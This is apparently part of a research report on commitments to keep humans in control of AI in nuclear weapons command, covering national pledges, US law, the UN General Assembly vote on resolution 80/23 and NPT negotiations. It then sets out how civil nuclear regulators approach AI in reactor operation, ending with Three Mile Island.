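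It is unclear whether Pakistan has committed itself to human control over its own nuclear weapons. In its response to a UN resolution on military AI, it noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supported this principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the NPT, that term covers only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so Pakistan may have been urging others to follow the principle without promising to follow it itself. However, Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which suggests that it does accept the principle for itself. It also favours the term "meaningful human control", which Russia wants to keep out of agreements.

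Israel does not acknowledge its nuclear weapons, so it could hardly describe who controls them, and its silence reveals little about its practice. Its prime minister probably needs the approval of a second authority to use them, which suggests that Israel prefers human checks on the final decision. That does not show how it uses software for warning or planning.

North Korea has made no promise of human control, and of the nine nuclear-armed states it has come closest to writing automatic retaliation into law. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" could refer to standing orders to officers, as in American arrangements during the Cold War, rather than to a launch by computer. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built a machine for this purpose.

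### What binds and what only declares

None of the international statements is legally binding, and none includes a way to verify that governments keep their word. A government can also drop its own policy of human control without breaking any law. These commitments can still matter, because a president who wanted to automate a step would have to explain the change to allies, and officers who objected could quote their own government's policy.

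| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French statement, 2022 | Informing and executing decisions | Political promise |
| US declaration on military AI, final version, 2023 | Military AI in general | Non-binding guidelines |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Informing and executing decisions | Non-binding appeal |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political affirmation, in separate readouts |
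| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Executing the president's decisions | Law, but only as a statement of policy |
| A Coruña document, 2026 | Military AI in general | Non-binding recommendations |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Informing and executing decisions | Executive policy |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | "Major military actions" | Officials' spoken accounts |

Only one of these texts is a law. Congress used its annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 to set out a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, confirms that the section was enacted and gives its title, which begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion. But the section goes further than an opinion by making it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the safeguards on nuclear weapons. These include checking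 messages from commanders and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

Congress kept "executing" from the 2022 promise but left out "informing". A program that replaced the crews who turn the keys would therefore conflict with section 1638, but one that replaced the warning analysts might not. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, supports this reading in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. It says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. Encode also says the law "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making, which is too optimistic because "should not compromise" is a standard for officials to apply, and the section bans no particular system and sets no penalty.

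In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced an earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have prohibited spending federal money on using an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for one. This ban would have had more force than a statement of policy, because officials may not lawfully spend money for a purpose that Congress has forbidden. Congress did not pass the bill. It covered only launching and targeting, so a program that only advised the president would probably have been legal.

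More recent legislation deals with military AI in general. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, and none of those they single out is specifically about nuclear command. One of them, section 1061, concerns the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department's own staff, but the deputy defense secretary can waive its review process for an urgent military need. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver to Congress within 30 days, so Congress may not learn of a waiver until after it is granted.

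Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for much more advanced AI. By 31 January 2027 it must send Congress a strategy that includes safeguards for "appropriate human decision-making". The committee has no budget or staff of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Nothing suggests he meant nuclear weapons, but he did not exempt them in the lines Basumallik and colleagues quote.

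Congress may still add to these commitments. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd. Drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act that summer also contained provisions on autonomous weapons.

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act may be the most practical provision for nuclear command, although it does not mention the subject. It requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems against a common standard by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this could leave out some of the most powerful systems, because few people may have access to them. A program that helps a handful of officers brief the president on a missile attack could easily fall below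 the threshold.

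## What have UN bodies asked for, and why did nuclear-armed states resist?

Several nuclear-armed states had already promised to keep their nuclear weapons under human control when Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to demand this of all nuclear-armed states. The Assembly did so on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, and the other three had abstained in the earlier committee vote. The resolution covers much more than the decision to launch, which helps explain how states' votes fit with their promises.

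### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The resolution has nine introductory paragraphs and four operative ones. The introduction warns that AI could weaken human control, distort the information leaders receive and leave them less time to respond. Its sixth paragraph lists technical faults, including malfunction, intrusion, bias and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). The seventh and eighth note that China, the United States, France and Britain have promised human control, and the ninth acknowledges that AI could help to verify disarmament.

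In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. The demand names no country, so it covers all nine nuclear-armed states.

This demand goes much further than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It applies to all of the roughly 250 systems in American nuclear command. It also lacks a qualifier like "critical", which appears in the American, British and French promise of 2022 and would let a government exempt minor steps. It covers older automation too, because AI systems are only "included" among the systems it applies to. If Russia's Perimeter can send a launch order without an officer, using it that way would violate the demand even if the system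 contains no machine learning.

The resolution's demand is broad but may not be very strict, because a person can control and oversee a system without taking part in each of its actions. The 2022 promise probably rules out a program that assesses a missile attack without any analyst looking at the data. Under the resolution, though, a government could argue that an officer who supervises the program and can switch it off has both control and oversight. The resolution also doesn't mention early warning by name, so a government that defines command and control narrowly could exclude its satellites and radars.

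The second paragraph addresses only "nuclear-weapon States", meaning the five recognized by the NPT, although India also uses the term for itself. The Assembly urges those that have not yet done so to publish policies that keep these systems under human control and explain how. The policies should also state that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This wording is odd because software that detects missiles and automatically summons the president has, in a sense, initiated a decision. The drafters presumably meant a decision to fire. Reporting on the policies is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security".

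The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members. The fourth puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, so the First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does, was due to return to it in October and November 2026. It is unclear what, if anything, the committee decided.

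### How the nine voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

It does not name the countries that abstained. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the roll call from the committee vote on 31 October, which approved the draft by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the three voted against the draft in December, and the number of abstentions stayed the same, so they very probably abstained again.

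The committee also voted separately on the paragraph about AI's technical faults and the paragraph that put the subject on the 2026 agenda. The last column of the table shows the full Assembly's vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general.

| State | Nuclear AI text as a whole | Technical faults | Return in 2026 | Companion text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Against |
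| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
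| Pakistan | Abstained | In favour | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |

Most US allies abstained in committee, including Japan, South Korea and every NATO member without nuclear weapons of its own. South Korea also voted against the paragraph on technical faults, although it had hosted the summit that produced the Seoul Blueprint. Two other allies, Australia and New Zealand, voted for the whole text.

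On the same day, the Assembly voted 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The two resolutions had almost the same number of supporters, but five times as many states opposed the one on the ban treaty. China and Japan, for example, voted against the ban treaty resolution in committee and abstained on the AI one. Governments that reject a nuclear ban evidently objected much less to human control, though few of them voted for it.

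### The reasons they gave

Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate made three objections the day before the committee vote, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. He called it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider subject of strategic stability. He wanted the discussion to take place mainly among nuclear-armed states because it touched on extremely sensitive matters. He also argued that the text was premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations.

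China was much friendlier to the draft. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft's aim of reducing nuclear risks. China abstained because it thought some paragraphs overemphasized the dangers of military AI and dealt with sensitive command systems without addressing the legitimate concerns of nuclear-weapon states. It did not list those concerns, but one may be secrecy, since China also told the committee that transparency measures should be voluntary and suit each country's circumstances.

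The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that on 3 November India's delegate accepted that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. But he shared Russia's concern about the lack of common definitions, thought AI might improve nuclear command, and did not want governments to stigmatise a whole technology.

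Pakistan's vote is the hardest to explain. It had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint and voted for the paragraph on technical faults, which even Switzerland, a supporter of the resolution, found too sweeping, but it abstained on the resolution as a whole. When Pakistan explained its votes on other nuclear resolutions on 30 October, it repeatedly objected to texts that tied it to the NPT, which it has never joined. It may have abstained here for the same reason, because the third paragraph refers to meetings of the treaty's members, but this is a guess.

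On 30 October and 3 November, Israel explained its votes on several nuclear resolutions but did not mention this one. North Korea spoke on 30 October about its right to have nuclear weapons and said no committee resolution should put that right up for discussion. A government with that view would probably oppose almost any UN demand about how it runs its nuclear forces.

France delivered a joint explanation for itself, Britain and the United States on the day of the committee vote. The American delegate later cited it as the three governments' position on "a number of other resolutions" about nuclear weapons, but did not name the resolutions. Their votes show at least that they rejected more than the demand itself, because they also voted against both paragraphs that the committee voted on separately.

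Some of the criticism came from states without nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what makes human control of nuclear weapons different and said too little about next steps. It also thought that malfunction and intrusion were problems of digital systems generally, and that the draft might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. Australia supported the text as a signal about "human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is much narrower than the wording of the first paragraph. These different readings among supporters give Russia's complaint about interpretation some basis.

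### The separate quarrel over military AI

The companion to the nuclear resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security*, covers military AI in general and set up informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against.

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the best-known American objection, the delegation's warning that this text could lead to a global regime for "centralized control over a critical technology". That is an objection to international regulation of AI and does not address who should order a nuclear launch. The American opposition was also new. In 2024, under the Biden administration, only Russia and North Korea opposed the first version of the companion text in committee,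 according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Klare notes that the United States voted for it that year.

Klare describes the American vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with the same outlook. He is probably right, but that outlook doesn't explain why Britain and France voted against the nuclear text without opposing the companion. They must have objected to something other than AI rules in general. They may have disliked the breadth of the demand, the references to disarmament, or the idea of the Assembly instructing them on nuclear command at all.

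### The sentence that vanished from the NPT drafts

The General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of every nuclear-armed state. The conferences that review the NPT every few years work by consensus, so any member can block the outcome. Even so, the review conference was about as favourable a setting as a commitment to human control was likely to get. All five nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty, and a text they accepted there would carry more weight than one they had voted against. The United States, Britain and France had also used the previous conference, in 2022, to publish their own promise of human control.

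The four-week 2026 conference ended in May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said he had produced four versions of a final document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the initial draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to measures against the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces and against interference with command systems. The last version, Rev.4, dropped all of these references. It kept a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies, along with passages on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and voluntary steps against miscalculation.

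The UN account does not show which revision dropped the human-control language, who defended it or who wanted it out. Russia is an obvious candidate for wanting it out, given its speech the previous October, but the United States, Britain and France had also voted against the Assembly's resolution. The deletion did not single out AI, since the disarmament section also lost its criticism of growing arsenals and its references to no first use, a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty, and a halt to producing material for bombs. Nuclear-weapon states have long disagreed about those subjects, but all five had made some statement of their own in favour of human control or involvement.

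The negotiating process made it easy for a sentence to be dropped. In the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), a transcript from 18 May, delegates go through the second revision of the text paragraph by paragraph. Several argue over whether "diplomatic" means the same as "peaceful". Russia asks to delete a reference to Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, so that principles such as transparency would apply to every obligation under the treaty and not just to disarmament. Delegates could not settle disagreements by a vote, so anyone who wanted to keep the language on human control would have had to persuade every government that objected.

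The conference then failed for a different reason. Rev.4 still stated that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and members could not agree on that passage, only months after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. Do therefore never put the document forward for adoption. The American delegate said that Washington had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4, and Russia regretted that the conference never had the chance to adopt it. If the conference had succeeded, its final document would probably not have mentioned human control. The conference was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement, and the next is not due until 2031.

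### The ban treaty's call

On 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference in New York, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The treaty, in force since January 2021, forbids its parties to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, among other things. None of its 75 parties is nuclear-armed. They warned that AI and other new technologies could increase the risks in nuclear command, control and communications and in "early warning systems". By naming early warning, they avoided the doubt that the Assembly's resolution leaves.

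Mexico had also pressed the issue at a forum held shortly before the conference. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, discussed the risks of putting AI into nuclear weapons systems. Participants heard that AI could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, but this is weak evidence of what they think about AI. They stay out of the treaty because they reject its purpose, and they would almost certainly have boycotted the conference whatever its declaration said about AI. Several had repeated their objections to the treaty in the First Committee a year earlier. France called it incompatible with the NPT, Pakistan said it ignored the security concerns of states that rely on nuclear deterrence, and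 Israel said it created no obligations for states that had not joined.

Attendance was otherwise high. Another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty took part, and 46 came as observers, for a total of 147, or about three-quarters of the UN's members. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even in their absence, citing a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law for test victims. Even if the conference helped bring these about, they concern past tests, and a government can compensate victims without giving up any freedom over how it commands its weapons today.

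### Unwilling to be bound, or unhappy with the text?

The six votes against the resolution look like a refusal to accept any outside rule, because the resolution was mild. It created no new body, cost nothing and let governments decide what to report. Egypt complained that Mexico had weakened the draft considerably to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which still did not support it. Five of the six also voted against returning to the subject in 2026, although a government that objected only to the wording would normally want a chance to improve it.

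The American vote on that last point may have been partly about workload, since the United States asked on 3 November for the Assembly to hold its recurring nuclear votes every two or three years instead of annually. Russia has no such explanation on record. Its argument about definitions is also less convincing because it used the idea of human involvement to describe its own policy in its report to the 2026 NPT conference.

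There is also good evidence that the dispute was about the resolution's text. Britain and France had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, whose wording on human control is in some ways more demanding than the resolution's. China praised parts of the draft, and India restated the central principle while abstaining. The references to disarmament probably mattered too, but less than they might seem to. The phrase "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons appears in three of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, but four nuclear-armed states accepted the Seoul Blueprint, which has a similar clause.

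The two explanations overlap. A government can sincerely intend that a president will make the launch decision and still want software to route orders, filter sensor data and rank options without having to justify each use to the UN. The Seoul text allows this, while the Assembly's resolution covers whole systems and asks for published policies on how people will control them. Governments that object to the resolution are disputing its wording, but they are also refusing to be bound on everything short of the launch decision, where they are most likely to use AI.

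This explanation fits Britain, France, China and India best. It also fits the United States, although the United States had turned against international AI rules in general. Russia seems more reluctant than the others, because it objected to the forum, the timing and the concepts. Israel and North Korea would probably have voted the same way on any text that covered their nuclear forces.

The failure to agree on language in the NPT drafts is harder to excuse. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear powers was no reason to refuse there, since all five nuclear-weapon states took part and any of them could have insisted on narrower language. They could have agreed to say only that people decide on nuclear use, which each of them already claims as its policy. At least one government apparently preferred to leave out even that statement, or did not care enough to keep it.

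### What a non-binding resolution can still change

The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands", because the General Assembly cannot impose obligations on its members in matters like this. It is also unlikely to become customary law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can sometimes help to show that a legal rule is emerging, but found that earlier resolutions against nuclear weapons fell short of establishing one, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has fewer opponents, but they include most of the states whose conduct it is meant to govern.

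The resolution has had at least one visible effect, which was to give India an occasion to put its position on record. When explaining why his country had abstained, India's delegate said that humans would take decisions on nuclear use, and other governments can now quote that statement. India's foreign secretary made a similar promise in Geneva three months later. Russia and the United States both voted against the resolution, but their 2026 reports to the NPT conference described their policies on human involvement, which is roughly what the resolution's second paragraph asks for. They might well have done so anyway, since those reports are a normal part of the NPT process.

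The request for published policies could be more useful than the demand for control because it gives members of parliament, journalists and allied governments something specific to ask for. A minister who says that people will always be in control can be asked which systems that covers, who supervises them and whether anyone checks the warning data before it reaches the leader. Britain and France could answer most of those questions without revealing how their systems work or changing their votes.

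## How does the nuclear energy industry decide what AI may do, and does that carry over to weapons?

Nuclear power regulators have to decide, system by system, what software may do without a person. Most nuclear-armed states resisted that level of detail when the UN asked for it. Civil regulators allow some actions without a human decision. Reactors shut down automatically in an emergency, and their designers try to ensure that operators don't have to act in a hurry. But regulators are far more cautious about software that learns, and as far as the public record shows, no such software controls a commercial power reactor.

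### Layers, backups and automatic shutdown

Reactor fuel stays dangerous after the chain reaction stops because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. This heat is about 6 or 7% of full power in the first moments and around 1% a few hours later, and without cooling the fuel can melt. A reactor is therefore safe when it has shut down and still has cooling.

Engineers give a nuclear reactor several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure causes a disaster. This approach is called defence in depth. Careful design and maintenance prevent most faults, and control systems correct small ones. If those layers fail, safety systems shut the reactor down and cool it, and a containment building holds in most of what leaks out.

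Automatic shutdown normally follows fixed rules. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure and temperature, often through four separate channels, and the reactor shuts down if the readings from any two of the four pass a set limit. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting the current lets the rods drop and stops the chain reaction within a few seconds, so a power failure also shuts the reactor down.

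Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency. The system fails only if at least three of the four miss it, which would happen about 4 times in a million if the failures were independent. But suppose one in twenty of each channel's misses comes from a fault that all four share, such as a software error. All four then fail together about 500 times in a million, and the shared fault accounts for nearly all the risk.

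Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding a fifth identical channel would hardly reduce the risk. A backup that works on a different principle helps much more. If the backup misses one emergency in a thousand, for reasons unrelated to the main system's failures, both systems fail together about once in two million emergencies. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, for example, has a computerised protection system and a separate one that uses magnetic circuits and no software.

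The different backup can also be a person. In February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal. They had the same design and had been maintained equally poorly. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

### Why a learning system is hard to license

Before approving safety equipment, a regulator wants to know how it can fail and how often. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) write that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety.

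Engineers could freeze an AI model, run it through tens of thousands of simulated emergencies, and count its failures without understanding how it works. But the count would be useful only if the simulations resembled the emergencies the plant will actually face. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to provide many examples, and missile warning has the same problem.

The count also starts again whenever engineers retrain the model. Even without retraining, sensors age and plants change, so the data a model receives can gradually stop resembling the data it learned from. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) warns that normal operation can cause this change, called data drift.

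Operators can learn an ordinary shutdown circuit well enough to notice when it malfunctions, but they cannot do this with a large neural network. The IAEA says that safety-critical uses normally favour models that people can understand over more accurate ones that they cannot. Even an explainable model can give a wrong answer that opens a valve. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes how regulators and companies worked through a trial case on detecting faults in live plant data. They concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and they still considered defence in depth fundamental.

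The regulators' most promising solution is to rely for safety on a simple conventional device that limits what the AI can do. For instance, an AI program might adjust a pump's speed to save energy, while a fixed circuit rejects any speed outside a safe range. If every permitted output is safe, the regulator can approve the whole arrangement without knowing how often the AI fails. This works for a pump because engineers can work out the safe range beforehand. Where no conventional device could prevent the harm, the three regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify.

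They also give an example of how AI could reduce safety without touching a safety system. A program that nobody would have classed as safety equipment analyzes the turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often. Each stop can force the reactor to shut down, so the shutdown system has to work more often than its designers intended.

### What the regulators ask for

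The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 sorts uses of AI into levels by how much they rely on people. The NRC calls the levels "notional" and expects higher ones to need more scrutiny.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Nothing |
| 1: Insight | A person, with help from the machine | Gives guidance or automates office work, without affecting safety or control |
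| 2: Collaboration | A person, after checking the machine's advice | Makes recommendations that could affect safety |
| 3: Operation | The machine, under human supervision | Makes decisions and runs equipment |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The machine alone | Runs and adapts the system without relying on human oversight |

Automatic shutdown uses no AI, so it would fall under Level 0 even though no person approves it. It follows fixed rules, which the NRC calls automation. In what the NRC calls an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the machine acts and what it does.

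The joint paper's second measure is how much harm a failure could do. If the harm could be serious, the three regulators ask whether anyone can check the output before it takes effect. Engineers have time to check the output of a program that helps design a safety system, but they may not have time to check that of an algorithm that controls the reactor. In that case, either the algorithm has to work or something more robust has to make up for its failure.

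To guard against automation bias, the regulators suggest displays that show when the AI is uncertain, training in recognising its failures, and clear procedures for taking control from it and giving control back. None of this is binding. The paper states that it contains neither requirements nor guidance, and an approval in one of the three countries does not oblige the others to follow.

The IAEA proposes introducing AI gradually. A system would first make recommendations alongside normal operation, then take on tasks under supervision, and perhaps eventually run by itself. But even a long trial would consist almost entirely of ordinary days, so a system could match experienced operators' decisions for years and still fail in its first emergency.

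The IAEA's report is also not entirely consistent about AI control of reactors. It recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control, but elsewhere it describes an AI system for controlling a reactor within strict limits and another for emergency shutdown with a manual or automatic backup. These passages are consistent only if isolation is a plant's starting point rather than a permanent rule. The report leaves safety and security to a separate publication, and its recommendations are the views of experts, not a consensus of the agency's members.

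The NRC has not written separate rules for AI. NRC staff reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that the existing framework was generally sufficient, though some areas might need clarification. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that an NRC data scientist repeated that view in February 2025 but said the agency was considering more specific requirements.

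One gap exists because the old rules were written for plants with people present. Nuclear Engineering International points to guides on keeping a control room fit for humans, with clean air and low radiation. If AI ran the plant, this guidance might have to focus on protecting the equipment instead. Other gaps concern extra testing before an AI system starts work and regular checks afterwards.

Newer American documents focus more on the regulator's own use of AI than on what plants may do with it. The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, published in September 2025, mainly covers AI use inside the agency. A year later, officials were preparing a strategy for 2027 and beyond and wanted to judge it by how much paperwork it saved inspectors, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The NRC's website has also adopted the term "super intelligence",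 as an executive order of September 2026 required, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

### From document search to reactor control

The most widespread use of AI in American nuclear plants is searching documents. Staff must prove they follow the rules, report incidents and record their responses, and the archives run to millions of pages. In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon and several industry groups made a search assistant, NIVA, available to the whole American fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants, one for regulatory and technical documents and one for operating experience. Early users included Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, during what Nuclear Engineering International describes as a six-month pilot.

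Almost all of the 94 operating American reactors gained access to AI tools in 2026, and most already use them, according to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. The headline, roughly "Operating US nuclear reactors connected to AI", is misleading because the tools connect to the plants' documents, not to the reactors. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, expects that running plants will still require people for the foreseeable future.

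Document search would normally belong at Level 1, but an engineer who gets an outdated limit or misses a relevant incident could still make a bad maintenance decision, much as in the regulators' turbine example. The risk is manageable as long as the tool cites its sources and the engineer reads them.

In September 2025, the IAEA reported that most proposed uses of AI were still being piloted. Several plants were already using AI to sort defect reports by severity. Field trials were testing software that searches ultrasonic scans of welds and reactor vessel heads for possible flaws. An expert then examines the parts the software has marked. The software is well suited to this work because the scans are long and monotonous, and most contain no flaw. The main danger is that the software misses a crack, because the expert may never look at that part of the scan.

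Some companies have also begun replacing parts when sensor data suggest they are wearing out, instead of at fixed intervals. Other software helps engineers plan how to load and run the core. The IAEA gave an award in 2025 to a program that forecasts how close the fuel in boiling water reactors will come to its temperature limits, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. Blue Wave AI Labs developed the program with Constellation and Southern Nuclear. These forecasts can affect the reactor, but engineers make them in advance and can later compare them with measurements.

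Research on reactor control is more ambitious. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia are working on PROMETHEUS. Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes it as the laboratory's first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026) reports that the wider collaboration aims to halve development times and operating costs with "human-in-the-loop workflows". "Autonomous" and "human in the loop" are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different parts of the project.

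The project is at an early stage. Idaho National Laboratory plans to check its digital twin, a computer model that imitates a real reactor, against data from a small research reactor and from another, MARVEL, that was not yet operating when the laboratory described its plans. Success would be an advance, but it would not show that a learning system could handle an accident at a large power station.

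### The pressure to move faster

Data centres, many of them built for AI, are one reason for the hurry. They used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects that share to double by 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the UN in October 2026 that nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, partly because of this demand (Business Standard, *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief*, 2026).

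New reactor designs add an economic reason to replace people. Radiant, an American company, is developing a reactor that produces one megawatt of electricity, about a thousandth of what a large one does. At an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, it would earn at most about $876,000 a year. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock takes about five people, which would cost $750,000 a year at $150,000 each. Developers of small reactors therefore have a strong incentive to run them remotely or autonomously. More automated and connected designs may also be easier to hack, according to NDTV.

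The IAEA acknowledges that full human supervision can cancel out the savings from AI. A company that has bought the software therefore has a reason to supervise it less. Rian Bahran, an American energy official, told an IAEA conference in December 2025 that AI could limit human involvement in running a plant to 5%, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA*. It is unclear what the 5% would measure. The article warns against using AI as an excuse for deregulation.

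Licensing is speeding up too. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes an experiment in which AI turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. A team would normally need four to six weeks. People had already done the analysis, so the AI did not have to show that the reactor was safe. If companies can write applications this quickly, the regulator's reviewers could become the bottleneck.

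The NRC is losing some of those reviewers. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A 2025 presidential order requires faster approvals, and a new rule lets companies reuse evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has tested. Critics fear that secret military data could weaken civilian oversight. The NRC says it will still review every application independently and that its safety standards have not changed. In November 2026 it also narrowed the role of its outside committee of safety experts, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

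None of these changes lets AI control a reactor, but they leave the agency with less experience to draw on when a company asks for permission. Constellation is spending about $1.6 billion to restart a closed reactor by 2027 and sell its power to Microsoft for data centres, according to Data Center Frontier's *Nuclear Momentum Meets the Megawatt Test*. The reactor is at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, next to the one that partly melted in 1979.

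### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically started to inject more water.

The operators soon cut the flow sharply. An instrument showed a high water level in one part of the system, and they had learned in training never to let the system fill completely. They also thought the relief valve had closed because a light on the panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. No one stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

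The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the people in charge had left the emergency cooling on. Trained people overruled an automatic system that was right, which counts against citing nuclear power as proof that humans should always have the last word.

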